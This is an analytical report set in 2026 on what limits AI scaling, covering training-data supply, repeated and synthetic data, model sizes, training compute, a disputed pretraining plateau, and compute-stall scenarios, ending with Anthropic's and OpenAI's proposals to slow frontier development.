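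DeepSeek's dataset of 33 trillion tokens is 11% of the estimated stock and 2.2 times the size of Llama 3's from about two years earlier, so it reflects growth of 1.5-fold a year. If growth had continued at the earlier rate of 2.7-fold a year, the dataset would have had about 110 trillion tokens. If the largest disclosed datasets keep growing 1.5-fold a year, they will reach the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2031. Across the whole range of stock estimates, that date falls between 2029 and about 2035.

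This slowdown may reflect DeepSeek's limited compute rather than a shortage of text. Training its largest model took about 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

The developers with the most compute seldom publish their dataset sizes. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models, would need 18 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule. But DeepSeek's model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for any one token, and it was trained on about 670 tokens for each of those 49 billion. At that ratio, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need 106 trillion tokens, about a third of the stock. The 2024 forecast could therefore still be right.

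### Using the same text again

A developer who runs short of text can train on it more than once. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on the same text up to 16 times. For each one they worked out how much new text would have produced the same loss. Tokens in a second pass were worth 87–102% as much as new ones. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about

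2.7 × (D / N)^0.24

passes, where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats, and N the number of parameters. In their experiments this point came after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter and after about ten at 300. Five passes at an average of half value make a text go about three times as far (1 + 4 × 0.5), which fits the factor of two to five in the 2024 forecast.

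Beyond some point, repeating training data harms the model. On a fixed collection of a billion tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) likewise found that each extra pass does more damage than the last, especially when a large model has little unique text. Chai and Xiong's fitted model implies a technical ceiling, at least for the single training recipe they used. A fixed stock of text has a best model size and number of passes, and using more compute beyond that point makes the trained model worse.

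DeepSeek seems to be far from running out of training text. Its corpus has a little over 32 trillion tokens and its largest model trained on 33 trillion, so DeepSeek apparently used most of the text only once. Five passes would have given the model about 100 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the formula puts the half-value point at about eight passes. The formula comes from models thousands of times smaller, so the exact number means little. Still, if DeepSeek had run out of good text, it would presumably have repeated more of what it had.

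### Filtering, images and private archives

Better filters can find more usable text in the same web pages. The K2 team scored each page with three automatic classifiers and used the highest score, so a page was kept if any of them rated it well. DeepSeek removes pages that look machine-generated, because training on too much of that text can make a model's output narrower and less realistic. Epoch AI projected in 2024 that the indexed web, then roughly 500 trillion words, would grow by half by 2030. If models write much of the new text, the amount of human-written text will grow more slowly than the total.

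Images, video and audio could triple the supply, according to the same projection. That would delay a shortage by 13 months if datasets grow 2.7-fold a year, or by 2.7 years if they grow 1.5-fold. Both figures assume that a model learns as much about language and reasoning from a token of video as from a token of text, which nobody has established.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Using all of it would delay the exhaustion of training data by only a year and a half and would violate its writers' privacy. Rival companies also own different parts of it. Smaller licensed archives are easier to obtain, and DeepSeek lists licensed data alongside public data as a source for V4.

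### Text written by models

Synthetic data has improved considerably since the 2024 forecast, which described the evidence on it as mixed. One common method is to have a model rewrite web pages as tutorials, tables or lists of questions and answers. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this text a developer should use when the rewriting also takes compute.

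With unlimited web text, the best share of rewritten text in the training mixture rose from under 10% for the smallest runs to 32% at 10²² operations. The model trained on that 32% mixture had a loss about 7% lower than one trained only on the original text. It also predicted text better than the model that did the rewriting in 10 of 16 collections, although that model was trained with ten times as much compute.

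Some of that gain could have come from what the rewriter had learned from other data. Roberts and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with only 5 billion tokens of web text. Each rewriter was the same size as the model trained on its rewrites and had learned almost everything from the same 5 billion tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on the original text began to get worse after three passes. Adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run without them at every model size. The best share of rewrites for the largest model rose from 13% to 71% as its compute budget grew eightfold. A developer can thus get more out of a fixed stock of text without using a stronger model.

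Rewriting helped less when the original text was better, and for answering questions the original text alone was best until the compute budget reached about six passes. Roberts and colleagues also cite Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that purely rephrased text did worse than natural text, and Qin and colleagues (2025), who found that the benefit of synthetic mathematics levelled off at about 300 billion tokens. But paraphrases still helped Roberts and colleagues' largest model, which had 22 billion parameters, contrary to a more pessimistic projection that they would stop helping models above 7 billion.

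The K2 team used synthetic text on a much larger scale, for almost half of its 22 trillion tokens. It didn't check most of the solutions, reasoning that a long argument with a wrong answer still contains many correct steps. Variety was harder, because a model given similar prompts writes similar text. The team varied the prompts in billions of combinations and based many of them on documents from an index of 994 million web pages. This kind of synthetic data therefore produces more training text from what people have written, but still depends on it.

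Before its main runs, the K2 team compared mixtures of data by their average score on 13 benchmarks.

| Mixture | Measured at 1.5 billion parameters | Predicted at 31 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly web text | 36.6 | 57.4 |
| More instruction-style examples | 40.5 | 55.1 |

The instruction-style examples helped the small model more than web text did, but the team predicted that a large model would gain more from web text. The team chose the web-heavy mixture for its large models, so nobody has tested this prediction directly. If the prediction is right, demand for extra instruction-style examples saturates as models grow, while demand for ordinary web text does not.

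### Tasks that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning uses much less existing text. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes the behaviour that led to good scores more likely. Since the model writes the attempts itself, a developer can get thousands of them from one task. The developer has to supply the grader and an environment for the model to work in, such as a copy of a software project or a simulated customer.

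The K2 team built coding environments from pull requests, which are changes that programmers propose to a software project. For each environment, the team took the project as it was before the change and rewrote the pull request as an instruction. The grader runs tests that must fail on the old code and pass on the programmer's solution. Most pull requests were unsuitable, for example because they only changed documentation or the project would not run.

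A model trained in a narrow set of environments can also learn the wrong lesson. The K2 team trained a model on 2.3 million recorded coding sessions in which the project was always in a folder called "workspace". The model kept looking for that folder when the project was somewhere else. Its pass rate fell by 40% on tasks that did not give the location, and more sessions of the same kind would not have helped.

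Many tasks have no test that a computer can run. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a method in which the model grades its own attempts against written criteria, using only a few human judgments. This reduces the need for people to label many answers, but someone still has to write good criteria.

### Has the need for text fallen?

Some kinds of training need fewer new examples than developers expected. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared repeating a small set of examples with adding new ones, using the same amount of compute to teach a model to reason at length. Repetition could work better, even when new examples were available.

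In general training, however, developers would have little reason to spend compute on writing text if they no longer needed more of it. When the model rewriting the text is as large as the model being trained, producing a token takes about two thirds as much compute as training on it. The K2 team's synthetic text also included step-by-step solutions to 250 million mathematics problems, and people rarely publish their reasoning in such detail. So developers seem to be making text because the kind they want is scarce, although they leave a great deal of other text unused.

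*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) studies training mixtures in which one part is scarce and the rest is plentiful. A developer building a model for a less common language, for example, can partly make up for missing text with good text in another language.

Better training methods also reduce the text needed to reach a given level of ability, but as with compute, developers have used these gains to build better models. Scarcity of text hasn't stopped progress either, since OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen unusually fast in 2026.

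### What developers pay for data

Prices should show which data is scarce, but the known prices come from scattered deals and don't form a series that could be compared with a trend. They also differ enormously between kinds of data.

Developers pay little for most public web text beyond the cost of collecting and filtering it, though many copyright holders dispute developers' right to use it. Large, frequently updated sites can charge for access. Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year. Books cost far more per word. In a 2024 deal, HarperCollins licensed some of its titles for AI training at a reported $5,000 each for three years. For a 100,000-word title, that is about $37,500 per million tokens, while customers pay a few dollars for a million tokens from an AI model. At that price, a trillion tokens of books would cost $37.5 billion, or 75 times as much as the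 compute for one of the largest current training runs.

New human writing is expensive too. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Even at $200 billion, the text would cost more than $2,000 per million tokens. Developers can therefore pay people to write some good text, but not in the amounts that pretraining uses.

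AI developers pay well for small amounts of expert work. The recruiting company Mercor said in 2025 that the specialists it supplied to them earned more than $85 an hour on average. That year Anthropic also reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in twelve months on training environments. These figures suggest strong demand for difficult tasks and reliable graders, but they don't show whether prices have risen, and the reported plans could change.

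Even $1 billion is only about 2.5% of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that developers spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. By that test, compute is still the tighter limit. But the comparison understates what developers spend to overcome a data shortage, because the cost of generating synthetic data is counted as compute spending. If a model the same size as the one being trained generated 45% of the training tokens, which is the synthetic share of K2-Horizon's corpus, generating them would take about 23% of all the compute used.

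### Which kinds of data are scarce

The evidence points to different limits for different kinds of data.

| Kind of data | Likely limit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | Demand: developers discard much of it even when it is free | Fairly high |
| Good public human text | Supply: a ceiling that filtering, repetition and rewriting can raise | High that it exists, low on the date |
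| Private messages and posts | Supply: law, privacy and divided ownership | Fairly high |
| Instruction-style examples for pretraining | Demand: large models seem to gain less from extra ones | Low, since it rests on one team's prediction |
| Varied environments and reliable graders | Supply: a bottleneck that money and time can relieve | Moderate |

The greatest uncertainty is how much data the largest developers use, because they keep their datasets secret. If they already train on 100 trillion tokens, the supply of good public text could become their tightest limit before 2030. If they use closer to 20 trillion, they have enough text for several more years, even without better synthetic data. Many passes over the same text, or spending on data that grows faster than spending on compute, would be a sign of a shortage.

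## Model size and compute per training run

The largest developers keep the size of their models secret, as they do their datasets. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3, its 2020 flagship, had 175 billion parameters, but it has not published the size of any flagship since. Most later figures are outside analysts' estimates based on leaks, prices and how fast a model generates text.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of parameters. Such a model's size can be given as the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory it needs, or as the number active for each token, which determines how much arithmetic it needs.

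### Parameter counts since GPT-3

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 175 billion | Disclosed |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 540 billion | 540 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | Leak |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 200 billion | unknown | Outside estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 400 billion | unknown | Outside estimate |
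| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | Disclosed |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 3 trillion | unknown | Elon Musk's statement |
| Claude Opus 4 series | 2025–2026 | 3.6 trillion | 450 billion | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 2026 | 500 billion | unknown | Elon Musk's statement |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Disclosed |
| Claude Mythos | 2026 | perhaps 10 trillion | unknown | Outside guess |

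OpenAI's flagship model probably shrank after GPT-4. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $10 for GPT-4o by August 2024, and GPT-4o generated text much faster. Better chips would explain less than a twofold fall in price over that time. In December 2024, Epoch AI used such prices and speeds to estimate the sizes of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Anthropic's largest models have probably grown again. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Claude Mythos costs about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggests that it is about five times larger. But price is a rough guide to size. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025, probably without shrinking them by as much. Mythos costs only about 1.7 times as much as Opus did before that cut.

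Disclosed figures show a smaller change. DeepSeek's total parameters grew 2.4-fold from V3 to V4, but its active parameters grew only 1.3-fold. xAI's flagship became smaller in 2026, although Musk says the company is also training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. There is fairly good evidence of a dip and a recovery for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it doesn't establish how deep the dip was.

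### Why models stopped growing

Before 2022, developers trained models that were too large for their data. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would have trained a model with about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Developers corrected this by using fewer parameters and more data, which explains why some models of 2022 were smaller than GPT-3. According to the leak, GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or 46 per active parameter. OpenAI had therefore already made the correction, so it doesn't explain a drop in model size after GPT-4.

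Better training of small models is also a form of replacement, and the evidence for it is stronger. In June 2024 Anthropic began selling Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a fifth of the price of Claude 3 Opus, which it had released earlier that year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale on which the best models gain about 0.55 points a year. Sonnet scored 1.81 and Opus 1.67. Sonnet was also better at predicting text, with a pretraining loss of 0.279 to Opus's 0.295, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve, revealing three very strong internal models"). The gain therefore didn't come only from the later stages of training.

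Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. Under the Chinchilla rule, a sixfold saving in compute lets a developer match last year's model with about 40% as many parameters. Over the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, better methods would have allowed a model about a third of the size. The estimates in the table put GPT-4o at a ninth of GPT-4's size, so OpenAI probably had other reasons to shrink it. (The comparison is rough, because those estimates count total parameters and the calculation applies best to active ones.)

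Memory was a supply-side limit on model size. A model runs efficiently when all its parameters fit in the memory of chips that can exchange data quickly. Nvidia's standard server of eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes. If each parameter takes one byte and users' conversations need half the memory, the server can hold about 320 billion parameters. Under the same assumptions, a rack of 72 GB200 chips, with about 14 terabytes, can hold about 7 trillion.

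Developers can spread a larger model over several servers, as DeepSeek did with V3, but the slower connections between servers make each token more expensive. OpenAI must have done this with GPT-4 too if the leaked size is right. Memory limits therefore made large models expensive but not impossible. The strongest evidence that memory held back model size is that larger models followed when the new racks became common in 2025.

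### How usage changes the cheapest size

Serving cost is an unusual demand explanation because strong demand for tokens reduces a developer's demand for parameters. Each extra parameter raises the cost of every token customers use, whereas the developer pays for extra training data only once.

Suppose a developer can reach the quality it wants with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. Under a simplified scaling law where both exponents are 0.3 and both inputs contribute equally to the error at that point, a model half the size needs 24 trillion tokens to reach the same loss, and a model a quarter of the size needs 112 trillion. The table gives the total compute for training and inference, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP.

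| Parameters | Training only | 10 trillion tokens served | 100 trillion | 1 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 3.0 | 4.0 | 13 | 103 |
| 250 billion | 3.6 | 4.1 | 8.6 | 54 |
| 125 billion | 8.4 | 8.7 | 11 | 33 |

The largest model is cheapest if customers use 10 trillion tokens, and the smallest is if they use a quadrillion. Google's models processed about a quadrillion tokens every ten days in spring 2026. But training the smallest model would take more than a third of the estimated stock of good public text, so a developer can't keep shrinking its models this way.

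Serving cost could explain the smaller models of 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT and its rivals were gaining users quickly. Token use then kept growing about tenfold a year, so serving cost alone would have made the models of 2026 smaller still. But racks with more memory made large models cheaper to serve, and some customers became willing to pay more for difficult work.

A larger model can cost less for the same result. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* cites Noam Brown of OpenAI, who notes that a large model may reach an equally good answer in far fewer tokens. A model that costs five times as much per token saves money if it needs fewer than a fifth as many tokens. The advantage disappears for simple work. For example, the finance company Ramp discourages staff from using Opus 4.8 to write emails that the cheaper Sonnet could handle.

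Serving cost and better small models are the most convincing causes of the pause after GPT-4. Neither is a technical ceiling.

### GPT-4.5 as a test case

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 30 times and 15 times GPT-4o's prices. In April it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API, and did so in July. Some ChatGPT subscribers could still use the model.

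Chips were scarce when OpenAI launched GPT-4.5. Sam Altman said at the time that the company was "out of GPUs" and would have to delay access for most paying subscribers. OpenAI also warned developers from the start that it might not keep offering the model, because it had to balance serving it against building new ones.

But a company that is short of chips has a reason to keep the products that earn the most per chip. If developers had bought enough of GPT-4.5 at $150, OpenAI could have kept it and limited a less profitable product. Its decision to drop GPT-4.5 suggests that they didn't buy enough.

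They had good alternatives. The table shows each model's pretraining loss on OpenAI's own code and its score on AECI, Anthropic's index of capabilities, as 机器之心 reports them. Prices are from each model's release, except GPT-4o's, which is from early 2025.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | $10 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | $150 |
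| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | $60 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | $40 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The pretraining loss of o1 and o3 was almost the same as GPT-4o's, but reinforcement learning had taught them to reason at length before answering, which raised their scores more than increasing model size did. They also write many more tokens per answer, so o1 would have cost more than GPT-4.5 on a task where it needed over 2.5 times as many tokens. Ho and colleagues, using different benchmarks, also placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-4o but below o1.

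Buyers' reluctance is therefore the better explanation for the withdrawal, and the chip shortage probably hastened it. OpenAI has not published sales figures, so this is an inference from its prices and choices. Customers kept moving to more capable models, so their reluctance was not a sign of demand saturation. Reasoning training had become a cheaper way to provide the capability they wanted.

The larger base model was not a failed experiment either. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.5, released in 2026, has a similar loss to GPT-4.5. OpenAI could evidently sell a base model of that quality once it had added reasoning and could run it more cheaply.

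### Most Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that Kaplan's figure of less than 10²⁶ operations for most Claude models of 2026 includes reinforcement learning. Many of the models used considerably less.

Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the forecaster Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without contradicting Kaplan. The same may be true of Opus 5.5. A developer might also train a small model partly on the output of a larger one, and the small model's total may then leave out the compute used to train the larger one.

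Even so, the disclosure makes it unlikely that a shortage of chips or money kept these runs small. H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would take about 70 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. Renting them at $2.74 per chip-hour would cost about $190 million, or 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The company could have afforded much larger runs but chose to use most of its research compute for experiments, synthetic data and other work.

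Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 achieves as much as a run of 3.6 × 10²⁷ would have with 2024 methods. If it grows threefold, as an older estimate has it, the equivalent is 9 × 10²⁶, which is still more than the estimate for Grok 4. Better algorithms have thus replaced compute within a training run, while Anthropic's total spending on compute has kept growing fourfold a year. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ operations.

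Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because it has been urging lawmakers since June to lower the threshold for regulating large developers from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations. But other evidence also supports the argument. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, because reasoning training was bringing faster gains for the money.

Kaplan says that public estimates of training compute have run too high. The effect on trend lines depends on how the errors changed over time. If every estimate were four times too high, the growth rate would stay the same, and at fivefold annual growth each milestone would come about ten months later than estimated. But developers disclosed much more about their models in 2020 than they do now. If the figures for 2020 are right and those for 2026 are four times too high, true growth has been about 4.0-fold a year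 instead of fivefold. With a tenfold error in 2026, it would be 3.4-fold.

Nesov's revisions show that a fourfold error is plausible. After the disclosure, Nesov cut an estimate for Anthropic's next very large run from 6 × 10²⁷ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, though the two figures assume different number formats. The Epoch AI trend tracks the largest runs across all developers, so it could still hold if Anthropic's models are unusually small. Even so, forecasters should treat the trend's recent points as much less certain than its early ones.

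Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would postpone its next training run by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A pause in the compute trend in early 2027 could therefore be deliberate.

### Did pretraining hit a wall?

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, later released as GPT-4.5, was a smaller improvement on its predecessor than GPT-4 had been. The same month, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that "there is no wall". Outsiders could not judge the dispute because OpenAI did not publish its pretraining losses until November 2026.

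The published measure is log-perplexity, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4o scored 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, or about 47%, and an unreleased OpenAI model reached 0.732.

People who reported a plateau in 2024 were right about OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. GPT-4.5 was the exception. It is important evidence against a technical ceiling because OpenAI achieved a lower loss with a larger model within months of those reports.

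The sevenfold acceleration that Cotra and Denain found comes from fitting two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Other ways of fitting the trend give a fourfold to tenfold acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) ("METR suggests an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures").

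The slow early period makes the acceleration look larger. Loss fell by an average of about 0.057 a year between GPT-3.5 in late 2022 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and the rate since February is a little under three times that. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model in similar terms around March 2026, when the trend changed.

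Anthropic's losses somewhat support this explanation. Anthropic uses different test data, so its losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but their rate of change is informative. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model from November. The rate from April to November was about 0.043 a year, roughly double the earlier rate, though this compares an unreleased model with earlier ones at their release. If a general breakthrough in pretraining had caused OpenAI's sevenfold jump, Anthropic's curve would probably show a larger change.

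Measurement problems could explain part of the pattern. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the change would hide some of the progress in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test data is limited. Still, these problems would have to be large to explain the fall since GPT-5.2.

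Capability kept growing throughout the supposed plateau. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of benchmarks started rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. nostalgebraist, who writes about language models, splits the trend by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The dates may differ because the two companies adopted reasoning training at different times.

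The faster fall in loss has not produced a matching change in capability so far. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's shows a break in trend in early 2026. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that better use raises benchmark scores without changing pretraining loss. A forecaster who watched only loss would have seen stagnation in 2024 and a surge in 2026, while benchmarks showed rapid progress in both years.

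The 2024 claims were therefore right about a stall, but wrong if they meant that pretraining had reached its limit. OpenAI's chart gives the date of each model but not its compute, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training operations. If loss has kept falling along the old curve as compute grows, developers had only paused. A downward shift of the whole curve would mean that most of the improvement came from better methods.

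## What to expect after a stall, depending on its cause

Suppose a developer's research compute, which it uses for experiments and training runs, has been growing fourfold a year and then only doubles in 2028. The doubling time has gone from six months to a year, so the exponential growth rate has halved. The table shows how compute would change through the end of 2032 under five possible causes of the slowdown, with compute at the end of 2027 set to 1.

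| Cause | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Demand saturation | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Supply bottleneck | 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Technical ceiling | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Funding limit | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Deliberate restraint | 2 | 4 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |

The largest numbers are useful only for comparison. Even if chip performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year, reaching 1,024 would take about 140 times the 2027 level of spending.

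Under demand saturation, customers won't pay more for better models, so the developer has no reason to expand. Half of the capacity that suppliers built for the old trend is idle at the end of 2028, so rents fall. In the table, a valuable new use is assumed to appear at the start of 2030. The recovery starts quickly because the developer can rent the idle chips within months. Supply then limits it, because suppliers stopped building in 2029 and a data centre ordered in 2030 doesn't open until 2032. Without the new use, compute would stay at 2.

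A supply bottleneck keeps rents above trend, which gives suppliers a reason to build. If they start in early 2028 and need two years, fourfold growth returns in 2030 and the developer ends up one year behind the old trend.

Rents also stay high at a technical ceiling, but new construction can't raise the ceiling. The table assumes that the growth rate halves again every year, so compute approaches a maximum of 4. Developers would put more effort into algorithms and data.

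When limited funding causes the stall, growth can drop suddenly. In the table, investors fund no expansion in 2029 or 2030, then fund a doubling each year. Chip rental prices fall, as they do under saturation, but customers still use all of the developer's server capacity and pay normal prices for its output.

The last row assumes that the developer keeps buying chips at the old pace but uses the extra ones to serve customers. When it lifts its limit at the start of 2030, it can move those chips back to research and return to the old trend within a year.

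### How slower compute growth affects capability

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay more capable models, measuring capability by METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate. It starts from two simplified descriptions of the data: since 2019, the time horizon has doubled every seven months, and the compute used for research and development has also grown at a constant exponential rate.

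Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the horizon, C the training compute, A the algorithmic efficiency and E the compute used for experiments. The constant λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The function F can have any smooth shape. The first equation implies that

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

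where γ is the percentage increase in the horizon from one percent more training compute. If experimental compute grows steadily, the second equation makes algorithmic efficiency settle at a growth rate λ/β times as high. If experiments and training also keep constant shares of the total, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

Compute and the horizon have both grown at constant rates, so γ must have been constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the horizon.

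Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the whole multiplier about 0.89. If compute grew fourfold each year, the horizon would grow 3.4-fold each year, close to what METR observed. In the example above, the horizon would grow about 135-fold by the end of 2032 under the supply bottleneck but only about sixfold under the funding limit.

One test of whether γ is constant compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since the models in each family use the same algorithms. A single value of γ explained 91% of the remaining variation in horizons, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. But the largest models did slightly worse than a constant γ would predict, and two families are a small sample.

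OpenAI's 2025 spending projections imply that compute growth slows from about 2028. In a forecast based on them, a one-month horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability is delayed by only two years, but this becomes seven years if γ falls as compute grows, as results from the largest models hinted.

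The proportional rule is less accurate when compute stops growing, because algorithmic progress then takes longer to adjust. If λ and β are both one, constant experimental compute adds the same amount of efficiency every year. Efficiency that had been growing 3.5-fold a year would rise about sevenfold over the next five years, compared with more than 500-fold on the old trend. At a technical ceiling, better algorithms would therefore make up for only a small part of the lost growth, unless something other than compute drives research.

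### Whether AI research weakens the link

The second equation has no term for researchers, human or AI. Whitfill and colleagues note that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

AI systems that do research could matter much more, because their number can grow faster than a company's staff. If they made the effective research workforce grow tenfold a year, and compute had been growing fourfold a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by only about 28% under the same extended equation.

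METR's 2026 finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before conflicts with the assumption of a constant growth rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4-fold.

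More experimental compute could explain part of the acceleration. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 75% between the second and third quarters of 2026, though much of the increase came too late to affect the models METR studied.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had also sped up earlier, when reasoning models arrived, on three of four measures. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of doubling every 3.5 months would make horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have, and argues that AI companies achieved this faster doubling without faster growth in compute. But a new training method can give a one-off gain, after which the old relationship between compute and progress may return. AI-assisted research is a bigger problem for the model because each improvement can speed up the next.

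If compute growth slowed, capability growth would therefore probably slow by a smaller proportion. But Anthropic's compute was growing quickly throughout the period METR studied, so the acceleration doesn't show that progress could sustain itself without more compute.

### Companies that choose to slow down

In late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI argued for slower development. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described pacing as giving companies time to make their models safe, rather than halting training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to help build its successors.

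OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after a series of safety incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026) ("After Anthropic, OpenAI also calls for slowing AI development"). In November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed an adjustable limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss but didn't specify an initial level or a starting date, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes a 'speed limit' for AI and warns that AI may start accelerating itself in 2027").

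The effect of restraint depends on what the developer restricts. The table gives the median delays that Lifland (2026) modelled for several measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. These delays are highly uncertain.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
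| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic will try | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

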